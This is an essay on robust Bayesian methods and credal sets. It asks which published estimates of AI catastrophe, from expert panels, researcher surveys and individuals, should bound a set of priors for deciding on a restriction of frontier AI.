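# Which published estimates of AI danger should bound a set of prior probabilities

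## Sets of priors and the decisions they are meant to support

Robust Bayesian analysis, as Berger defines it in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, is the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The uncertain input here is the prior, the probability that an analyst gives to a hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand. People who study or build AI have published probabilities of an AI catastrophe that range from zero to above 99.9%, and a government that must decide whether to restrict AI cannot wait for them to agree. It can instead work with a set of priors and act only on conclusions that hold for every prior in the set. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, a review of the method's use in economics, treats the choice of that set as the key input to the analysis.

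### From a prior to a decision

Bayesian updating is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 2% corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, which convert back into the posterior, the probability after the evidence.

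Suppose a safety test finds behaviour that is five times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. An analyst who began at 2% moves to odds of 5 to 49, a probability of about 9.3%. An analyst who began at 0.1% and accepts the same likelihood ratio moves to about 0.5%. Both have reasoned correctly, but their estimates still differ by a factor of almost twenty because their priors were twenty times apart.

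Whether the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. A false alarm, which means acting when there is no danger, costs 1. A missed danger costs 99, and the right choice in either case costs nothing. Acting is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is 1 × (1 − *p*). Refraining is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is 99 × *p*. Acting is cheaper when

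99*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(1 + 99) = 1%.

This figure is the action threshold, which equals the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed danger. The threshold is 10% if the loss from a missed danger is nine times as large as the loss from a false alarm, and 0.1% if it is 999 times as large.

Every choice of priors should be tested against the decision whether to adopt a costly international restriction on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The restriction is worth adopting if the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 exceeds 1%. That threshold rests on stipulated costs that nobody has measured and on an unstated assumption about how well the restriction works. Because the restriction would cost something even if the danger were real, the 99 is best understood as the loss of 100 it would then avert, minus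 the cost of 1 it imposes in every case. If it averted only half of that loss, the threshold would double to 2%. Disagreement about whether a restriction would work should therefore affect the threshold, not the prior. The threshold should also be compared with the probability of catastrophe *without* the restriction, which not all published estimates measure.

### Credal sets and the unanimity rule

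The usual reason for using a set of priors instead of a single one is that a set can reflect how much evidence there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever seen the other tossed. Anyone forced to name a single probability of heads would probably say one half for both, which would hide the fact that only the first answer rests on evidence. A set of probabilities can record the difference by containing only one half for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second. But the width of a set is an imperfect measure of how much evidence there is, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other also leave a wide interval. Some of the disagreement over AI may be of that kind.

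A credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is the set of probabilities that an analysis treats as admissible. People often picture it as a committee in which each member holds one prior and updates on the evidence separately. The committee's opinion is the full set of updated probabilities. The smallest and largest probabilities of danger in the set are its lower and upper bounds.

Width here means the odds at the upper bound divided by the odds at the lower bound. For a set that runs from 0.5% to 5%, the odds are 1 to 199 and 1 to 19, so the width is about 10.5. Percentage points would be a poor measure of width because the gap between the bounds can grow even when every prior in the set is updated on the same evidence. Updating on the safety test with a likelihood ratio of five moves the bounds to about 2.5% and 20.8%, which widens the gap from 4.5 points to more than 18. The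 width in odds stays at 10.5 because the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds at both bounds.

That constancy holds only if every prior in the set is updated with the same likelihood ratio. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, confines his survey to uncertainty about the prior, partly because the prior is, or seems to be, the weakest link in Bayesian reasoning. He concedes that uncertainty about the sampling model, which fixes how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, is typically more important, but he leaves it to other statistical methods. People who disagree about AI often disagree about what a test result means as well as about their priors, so a set of priors captures only part of their disagreement.

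The analyst needs a rule to get from a credal set to a decision. Under the unanimity rule, the analyst chooses an option only if it is best under every prior in the set, and otherwise there is no verdict. Three invented intervals show the rule's possible results for the restriction on frontier AI.

| Credal set | Width | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of refraining | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
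| 2–5% | 2.6 | 0.95–0.98 | 1.98–4.95 | Act |
| 0.1–0.5% | 5.0 | 0.995–0.999 | 0.099–0.495 | Refrain |
| 0.5–5% | 10.5 | 0.95–0.995 | 0.495–4.95 | Undecided |

If the set of priors runs from 2% to 5%, the restriction has a lower expected loss than no restriction under every prior in the set. If it runs from 0.1% to 0.5%, the restriction has the higher expected loss under every prior, even though the two ends differ by a factor of five. A set from 0.5% to 5% includes priors on both sides of the threshold, so the analysis doesn't settle which option is better.

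Only the two bounds affected the decision in these cases. As *p* rises, the expected loss from acting falls and the expected loss from refraining rises, and the two are equal only at 1%. If both bounds are above 1%, every probability between them also favors acting. But a single admitted estimate of 0.5% puts the lower bound below 1%, even if a hundred others cluster around 3%. This is why the argument over which estimates to admit is mostly about the outermost ones, and why a rule that looks cautious can let whoever holds the most unusual view determine the decision.

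Being undecided differs from being indifferent, as a small change in the stakes shows. An analyst with a single posterior of exactly 1% is indifferent, so any reduction in the cost of the restriction tips her in favour of it. If diplomats cut that cost by a tenth, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.9%. An analyst using the set of 0.5–5% remains undecided, because the set still straddles the threshold.

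Levi thought deliberation could continue past that point. *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (Levi 1985) uses the example of an urn that holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability of drawing red is one third, and the probability of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. If someone can bet on either red or black to win $100, red is the better bet under some permissible priors and black is better under others. Levi calls an option E-admissible if it is best under at least one permissible prior. Both bets are E-admissible, and he then allows a further test, such as choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, which here is red.

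Applied to the restriction on AI, that tie-breaker would recommend acting for almost any set that straddles the threshold, however low the set's lower bound. This is because it compares worst cases, and the expected loss from acting can never exceed 1, while the expected loss from refraining exceeds 1 once the upper bound passes about 1.01%. An analyst may have good reasons to want that much caution, but those reasons concern attitudes to risk, and the unanimity rule keeps them out of the choice of priors by leaving the case undecided.

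### Reasonable priors or a reasonable class

Statisticians use the same mathematics for sets of priors but disagree about what a set is. Pericchi distinguishes two readings, which he had discussed with Peter Walley in 1991. On the individual reading, the analyst has judged each prior in the set separately, and each is a sensible opinion for someone with the available information. On the collective reading, the set as a whole models uncertainty through its upper and lower probabilities, and the features of any one member are unimportant. Pericchi describes the aim of the collective reading as "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors".

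Most robust Bayesian work follows the individual reading. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, starts from Berger's statement that an answer is good only if any reasonable model and prior would give roughly the same answer. Lavine therefore tries to choose a class that includes almost all reasonable priors and almost no unreasonable ones. If the answers fall within a small range, the analyst can state them with confidence. If they vary widely, her conclusion depends on a choice the evidence has not settled.

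An example of Pericchi's illustrates the collective reading. An analyst measures an unknown quantity with an error of known size and wants to assume nothing beforehand about where the quantity lies. Her class contains one prior centred on each point of the number line, all with the same peaked shape and spread. Nobody would defend, on its own, the prior centred a million units from any plausible value. But the class needs such priors so that, as a whole, it favours no location over any other, and it still gives informative bounds once data arrive.

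A published estimate must meet a different test under each reading. Suppose a set has members at 0.5%, 2% and 5%, and someone proposes adding a figure of 3% that its author picked without any argument. On the individual reading, the figure fails because nobody can defend it. On the collective reading, whether to add it hardly matters, because the bounds stay the same. Now suppose a careful forecaster offers 0.01% with a detailed case for it. On the individual reading, her estimate is admitted if the case is defensible, and the lower bound drops fifty-fold. On the collective reading, however competent she is, the analyst must still judge whether 0.01% is a fair lower limit given everything known, and might reject it or adopt a bound that no forecaster has stated.

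An estimate of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. A set that includes such an estimate therefore always has a lower bound of zero and can never reach unanimity for acting. On the collective reading, this is a defect of the set and a reason to exclude the estimate, but on the individual reading it has no direct bearing, and the estimate should be judged by the argument its author can give for it.

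Levi draws a similar distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. In the "black box" use of sets, the agent has one true prior and the set records ignorance of which it is. In the other use, several priors are equally permissible and no hidden fact picks one out. An undecided verdict in the black-box case looks like a measurement problem that could be solved by learning more about what the agent believes. Where several priors are permissible, an undecided verdict may be the right response to the evidence. The black-box picture is a poor fit for a set that an analyst assembles from many people's published estimates, because there is no single agent whose true prior the set is meant to contain.

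Pericchi reports four criteria that Berger proposed for choosing a class of priors. The class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, big enough to reflect the uncertainty in the prior, and extensible to problems with many unknown quantities. For a single yes-or-no hypothesis about catastrophe, computation is trivial and the last criterion matters little, unless an analyst breaks the catastrophe into a chain of separate events. The remaining criteria are ease of interpretation and size. Berger's criteria set a minimum size but no maximum, so on their own they would allow every number from 0 to 1. Pericchi observes that the class of all priors is seldom useful, because its posterior bounds are usually 0 and 1 as well. Lavine's aim of excluding nearly all unreasonable priors would limit the class, but only for someone who can already tell which priors are unreasonable,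 and the people publishing estimates of AI danger disagree about exactly that.

There are five views on which published estimates should bound the set. The most inclusive admits every estimate. It can draw on Stewart and Ojea Quintana's argument, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, that a group's opinion need not be a single probability distribution. Robust statisticians have more often started from one central prior and added its neighbours. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, do this by mixing a base prior with others in a proportion that reflects how far wrong the base might be. A third view selects or weights the estimates by the expertise of the people who made them. A fourth disregards who made them and chooses priors based on the evidence and the stakes of the decision. Critics of the whole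 approach would replace the set with a single probability, such as an average of the published figures.

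## What the published estimates say and what each one measures

Analysts who hold any of these views have to work with the same published estimates. People in the field call each estimate a P(doom), but the estimates differ in the harm they describe, the date by which it has to happen, and what the forecaster assumed about the pace of AI and the response of governments.

### Forecasting panels

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, contains the most recent panel figures. The institute regularly polls its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

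Panelists answered under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the median estimates for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute also asked about a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert put its probability at 62%. Someone citing this survey could therefore give either 2% or 62% as the experts' estimate of AI danger.

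The institute's older figures come from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made and debated forecasts from June to October 2022. The main outcome they forecast was extinction, which the organisers defined to include any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' median was 3%. Both figures still circulate widely, but they predate ChatGPT's release and are better read as a record of opinion in 2022.

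### Surveys of researchers and safety leaders

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences and journals four times since 2016. In its main question, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its *FAQ* explains that the group included disempowerment to cover outcomes that effectively end humanity without killing everyone. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the probability in an answer is for extinction. AI Impacts suspects that the share is low, partly because some respondents wrote in about other disasters.

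In 2023 the median answer to this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose only to 18.3%. The change in opinion was smaller than the doubling suggests, because respondents tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In the later survey the share was 51%.

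About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded, and the analysis included 1,580 of the respondents. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few people from the companies building the most advanced models, because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find researchers.

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The organisers did not name AI as the cause, so the 25% also covers nuclear war and pandemics, though the rest of the questionnaire was mostly about AI. The attendees had also chosen careers in reducing this kind of risk, which people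 who put it at one in a million are unlikely to do.

Self-selection can raise the figure further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a talk at Harvard, using an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the talk, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The paper attributes the difference from the 2023 survey to who attended, the years between the surveys, the use of bands instead of free answers, and the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question.

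| Group and date | Event | By | Assumption | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | None | 2.13% |
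| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | None | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause unstated | 2100 | None | 25% |

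*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. It warns that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo training data that includes the published expert surveys. Counting them as 241 more estimates would mostly mean counting those surveys again.

### What individuals have said

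The most extreme estimates come from individuals, usually in interviews or on social media, and few of these people specify an event and a date.

| Person | Date | Figure | Event, horizon and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | June 2024 | 0% | None specified |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 2021 | 0.00002% | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity; no date |
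| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | September 2026 | 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly"; no date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
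| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | Undated | Above 95% | No date |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Undated | 99.9% to 99.999999% | Within 100 years |

Several of these entries are less precise than they look. LeCun declined to give a number and said that AI was less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. Compilers of such estimates list him as below 0.01%, but the chance of extinction by asteroid this century is usually put at less than one in a million, so a literal reading would lower his figure at least a hundredfold. Hinton endorsed someone else's figure as not unreasonable, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." In 2024 he had said that his independent impression was above 50%, but that he came down to 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into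 account.

Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave very different estimates for different events. His often-quoted figure of about 50% is the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%.

People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat someone else's estimate. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, keeps them, noting that Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, named no date when he put the probability of extinction at about 50%. Hubinger's figure concerns future systems. He said in the same statement that "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

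In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote about a future in which transformative AI arrives very soon. He said he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover in that future were under 10% or over 90%. That range is closer to a credal set than to an estimate, but lists of P(doom) show it as "10–90%" alongside other people's single-number estimates.

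People who think the danger negligible are often missing from such lists because they refuse to give a number. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, has said only that extinction is "pretty unlikely". Others object in principle to putting a probability on something so poorly understood. Published estimates therefore probably under-represent people who think the danger is low, and an analyst who uses those estimates to bound a set of priors inherits that bias.

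### Spread inside the groups

A median doesn't show how far apart a group's answers are. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' highest answer for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest non-zero answer. Seven people across the superforecasters and experts answered exactly zero. They may have thought extinction impossible or rounded a tiny number down, and the data don't show which. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% astonished some readers, but it would not have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters.

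Discarding the outliers does not narrow the range much. Without the zeros and the top and bottom 5% of the remaining answers, the tournament forecasts run from about one in a million to 37%, so the highest odds are roughly 620,000 times the lowest. The 29 AI experts were closer together, with all but two between one in a thousand and near certainty.

Other groups show less spread, partly because of who belongs to them. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 AI Impacts survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. The middle half of these researchers spans a factor of 33 in odds, and its lower edge is exactly the 1% threshold for the restriction on frontier AI. The middle half of the safety leaders runs from 14% to 50%, a factor of about 6 in odds, and none of them answered below 5%. All 59 would favour the restriction if they accepted its stipulated costs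 and took their answers to be about AI.

Arguing with one another changed very few participants' minds in the tournament, even though the organisers paid them for persuasive rationales and for predicting one another's forecasts. The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed more about how soon AI could be dangerous enough to cause extinction than about whether it ever would be. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but the ratio fell to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100.

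An analyst using the tournament's data has to decide whether to count each group's median as one estimate, which gives 0.38% and 3%, or each forecaster's answer, which gives values from zero upwards.

### How the wording changes the answer

The largest recorded effect of wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's work with members of the public. When the institute asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the probability in the form "1 in X", after giving examples of rare events such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was about 1 in 30 million. (Another account of the result gives 1 in 15 million. Either way, the drop is around a millionfold.) The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which change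 lowered the estimates.

AI Impacts doubts that a similar effect inflated the estimates in its own survey. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents, although one would expect them to have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates. AI Impacts knows of no replication of the effect.

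AI Impacts concedes that many of its entries of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that this would not change the median and would barely change the mean. That is a fair defence of the median. The change could matter a great deal for a credal set, however, because its lower bound comes from those entries.

The AI Impacts surveys contain a smaller inconsistency of their own. In 2023 the group randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, and 10% for the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so no consistent person could give it the higher probability. The most likely explanation is that spelling out a cause made the outcome easier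 to imagine.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames the question. The responses rule out one concern, that committed believers produced the 5% median. Only 10% of respondents claimed a particular interest in the subject, and those who had thought about it little or not at all gave the same median as everyone else. But people who have barely considered a question may be especially likely to choose a figure that sounds small and responsible, such as 5%.

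Earlier estimates can also influence later ones. The tournament's organisers gave participants a list of seven previous forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, whose own forecast was 22%, suspected that others had treated the highest figures on the list as an upper limit. Agreement between two published medians is weak evidence if the second group had read the first group's answer.

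### Putting two estimates on the same footing

Two people disagree about AI danger only if they give different probabilities to the same event, by the same date and on the same assumptions. Probabilities of different events can still limit each other when one event includes the other. Extinction is also a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, so anyone's probability of catastrophe should be at least as high as their probability of extinction. The probabilities of catastrophe and disempowerment don't limit each other, because an AI-designed virus could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge, and AI systems could take over without killing anyone.

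The threshold for harm can matter as much as the kind of harm. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces further safeguards. The study counted more than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. The LEAP experts' figure for 2100 under rapid progress is also 10%, but the LEAP question requires more than 800 million deaths.

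Converting an estimate from one time horizon to another requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. Suppose Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% for the next decade. If each later decade carries the same risk, given survival until then, the probability of extinction by 2100 is about 54%. If the risk vanishes after the next decade, the probability stays at 10%. Hubinger has published only the ten-year figure, so an analyst would have to guess his view of later decades to choose between these.

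Conditions on the pace of AI have a large effect too. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply do all human work, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the main results because only some participants answered the later questions.)

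We can try all of these adjustments on two published probabilities of AI disaster by 2100, the LEAP experts' 10% and the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%. In odds, these are 1 to 9 and 1 to 262, a factor of 29 apart.

The estimates differ first in the event they cover. The 10% is for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the 0.38% is for extinction. The superforecasters also forecast a catastrophe of the LEAP kind, with a median of 2.13%, or odds of 1 to 46. Using that figure reduces the gap in odds from a factor of 29 to about 5.

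The horizon is 2100 in both cases, which leaves the condition. The 10% assumes rapid progress, while the 2.13% assumes nothing. To remove the assumption, the analyst weights the LEAP experts' two answers by the probability of each scenario:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the rapid scenario best matches the state of AI in 2030. Using 23% as a rough probability of rapid progress and assigning the rest to slow progress gives 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 3.8%, or odds of about 1 to 25. With this weighting, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 1.8.

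The last step is shaky. The 23% is a prediction about what panelists will say, which is not quite the probability that progress will be rapid. Some of the remaining weight belongs to scenarios with intermediate progress, which would raise the 3.8%, and medians do not combine exactly this way. But the conclusion does not depend much on the weight. As long as the risk from intermediate progress falls between the risks from slow and rapid progress, the unconditional figure is between 2% and 10%, and the factor is at most 5. Differences between the questions therefore account for most of the apparent 29-fold disagreement. The rest could reflect four years of AI progress, the difference between experts and superforecasters, or noise.

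The decision about frontier AI requires estimates that also assume governments do not adopt the restriction, and none of these groups stated that condition. An unconditional forecast allows for whatever the forecaster expects governments to do. Some LEAP panelists gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to provoke protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. Suppose a forecaster publishes 0.6%, thinks there is an even chance that governments will adopt the restriction, and believes it would remove the danger completely. Her probability without the restriction must be 1.2%, which is above the 1% threshold even though her published figure is below it. Williams did state the condition for the 70% estimate, whatever that estimate's merits.

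### Five illustrative values

Five of the published numbers are enough to show how the different rules for building a set behave.

| Value | Odds | Origin | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | Usual reading of LeCun, 2024 | Will AI wipe out humanity, at any time? |
| 0.38% | 1 to 262 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100? |
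| 3% | 1 to 32 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Will AI leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100? |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | AI safety leaders, 2026 | Will humanity be extinct or permanently disempowered by 2100, from any cause? |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | Yudkowsky, undated | Will AI bring about doom, at any time? |

Only the 0.38% and 3% estimates measure the same thing, so the gap between any other two reflects both disagreement and differences of definition. LeCun's estimate is below 0.01% and Yudkowsky's is above 95%, so the lowest and highest values are limits rather than point estimates. If all five values are treated as probabilities of the catastrophe that the restriction is meant to prevent, the highest odds are about 190,000 times the lowest. Two of the values, 0.01% and 0.38%, are below the 1% threshold, and the other three are above it.

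## The view that every published estimate belongs in the set

The most inclusive way to build a credal set is to admit every published estimate and take the hull, the smallest interval that contains them all. For the five illustrative values, the hull runs from 0.01% to 95%. The 1% threshold for the restriction on frontier AI falls inside that interval, so the analysis is inconclusive. Defenders of this approach accept that result and argue that choosing any narrower set would mean taking sides in a dispute that the evidence has not settled.

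### Levi's argument from shared agreement

Levi (1985), in *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry*, distinguishes two senses of "consensus". One is the agreement that the parties to a dispute may reach at the end of an inquiry. The other is what they already agree on at the beginning, which can serve as a basis for the inquiry because none of them contests it. Suppose two researchers agree that a model gave false answers in a safety test but disagree about whether its training caused them. They can keep the first claim, suspend judgment on the second, and design an experiment that neither regards as rigged.

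Stewart and Ojea Quintana explain how to do the same with probabilities. Suspending judgment between two probabilities means ruling out neither when calculating expected costs. If one forecaster puts the danger at 0.38% and another at 3%, neither accepts the other's figure, but both reject anything below 0.38% or above 3%, and the hull excludes those same values.

Averaging the two estimates would give 1.69%. Levi denies that this figure is a consensus of either kind, because neither forecaster believed it at the start and no investigation led them to it. He groups it with votes and bargains. A bargain may be the best that people with a deadline can manage, but this one also decides the policy question, because the restriction is worth adopting at 1.69% even though one forecaster's estimate counts against it.

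Levi adds that the parties need some good reason to investigate together, and that disagreement alone is not enough reason to open one's mind. His argument therefore covers what people should do once they have decided that a disagreement is worth resolving, but it doesn't oblige them to treat every disagreement that way.

### Why defenders reject the average

A second argument comes from the philosopher Martin Peterson's work on precaution. His "ecumenical principle" requires a precautionary assessment to consider all expert views, not only the most prominent ones. Under this principle, a policymaker must believe what every expert believes, may believe what at least some experts believe, and must not believe what no expert believes. Peterson applied the principle to beliefs without probabilities attached, because he expected policymakers to read too much precision into a combined probability.

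Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, shares the worry but thinks sets of probabilities answer it. He imagines two equally competent doctors, one who gives a treatment a 30% chance of reducing symptoms and one who gives it 90%. Averaging the two to 60% hides their disagreement and suggests that the evidence favours the treatment. Elkin would have the policymaker adopt both figures. He also argues that Peterson's version contradicts itself, because a policymaker permitted to believe whatever some experts believe could follow the influential ones and ignore the rest.

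The average of the five illustrative values is about 25%, but a minister who heard only that figure could not tell whether the forecasters agreed, which is a good reason to report the spread. Elkin also claims that a set of expert opinions matches the evidence exactly, but this is true only if each opinion is a reasonable response to the evidence. He can assume that about the doctors in his example, but nobody can assume it about everyone who has published a probability of AI catastrophe.

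The statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability can express agreement among experts as bets they would all accept. A lower probability is the highest price someone would pay for a ticket worth €1 if an event happens, and an upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell it. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, apply the idea to two forecasters who give rain a 40% and a 55% chance. Both would buy the ticket for less than 40 cents and sell it for more than 55, but they disagree about prices in between.

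Elkin and Wheeler argue that each forecaster should change one of their prices. The one at 55% learns that an equally well-informed colleague won't pay more than 40 cents, which is evidence that she has been willing to overpay. The one at 40% learns that he may have been selling for too little. If each takes the other seriously, both end up buying at 40 cents and selling at 55, which means adopting the whole interval. A forecaster who kept her original price would be treating the disagreement as uninformative.

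The argument depends on the two being peers, with the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning. People who publish estimates of AI danger differ in all three. If their evidence differs, the right answer may even lie outside the hull. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, and each moves to 3% after seeing a separate piece of evidence. If the two pieces are independent given the truth about the danger, someone who knew both should estimate about 8.7%, but the hull of the two estimates contains only 3%.

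Elkin and Wheeler also warn that credences mean little without a sound procedure for eliciting them. Betting is an awkward procedure here because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet that humanity will go extinct.

Elkin suggests pairing the set with maximality, a decision rule also associated with Walley. In Elkin's wording, an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected value under every probability in the set. Decision theorists usually state the rule in a weaker form, which excludes an act only if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability. The two versions agree when the experts are unanimous about the restriction. If the experts disagree, Elkin's version permits neither restricting nor refraining and the weaker version permits both, so neither settles the choice.

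### Values that nobody stated

The convex hull of 0.38% and 3% contains every weighted average of the two, including 1% and 2%, which neither forecaster proposed. Levi wants these averages included because each is a possible resolution of the conflict. People who have suspended judgment shouldn't rule out a resolution before they have looked into it.

This can affect a decision among more than two options. Suppose the government could also adopt a licensing scheme that costs 0.3 if there is no danger and 30 if there is.

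| Probability of danger | Expected cost of refraining | Expected cost of licensing | Expected cost of restricting | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.376 | 0.413 | 0.996 | Refraining |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.597 | 0.990 | Licensing |
| 3% | 2.970 | 1.191 | 0.970 | Restricting |

Licensing is the best option only if the probability is between about 0.43% and 2.28%. Both stated estimates fall outside that range, so if the set contains only those two, Levi's test of E-admissibility excludes licensing. Adding the other three illustrative values without the numbers between them would not change this, because they fall outside the range too. The hull contains 1%, so licensing passes the test. It would be odd for a government to dismiss licensing, the middle course, merely because nobody had published an estimate in that range.

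The case against convexity is that averaging two opinions can lose a judgment of independence that both share. In another of Elkin and Wheeler's examples, one forecaster gives rain a 40% chance and heads on a biased coin a 20% chance, and the other gives 55% and 60%. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. If they average their probabilities for each combination of coin and weather, heads with rain gets 20.5%, but multiplying their average probabilities of heads and of rain gives only 19%. Anyone who held the averaged opinion would think that heads raised the chance of rain from 47.5% to about 51%, and would pay to learn how the coin had landed. The same problem can arise when forecasters break an AI catastrophe into steps that they all regard as independent.

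But the connection that appears in the average is sometimes real. Elkin and Wheeler describe two people who know that two urns have the same contents, 99 balls of one colour and one of the other. One is certain that most are red, the other that most are white, and each considers a draw from the first urn irrelevant to the second. Once they discover their disagreement, the first draw becomes excellent evidence about the second urn. Disagreement about AI safety training may be like this, since a failure at one company would be evidence about the methods other companies use.

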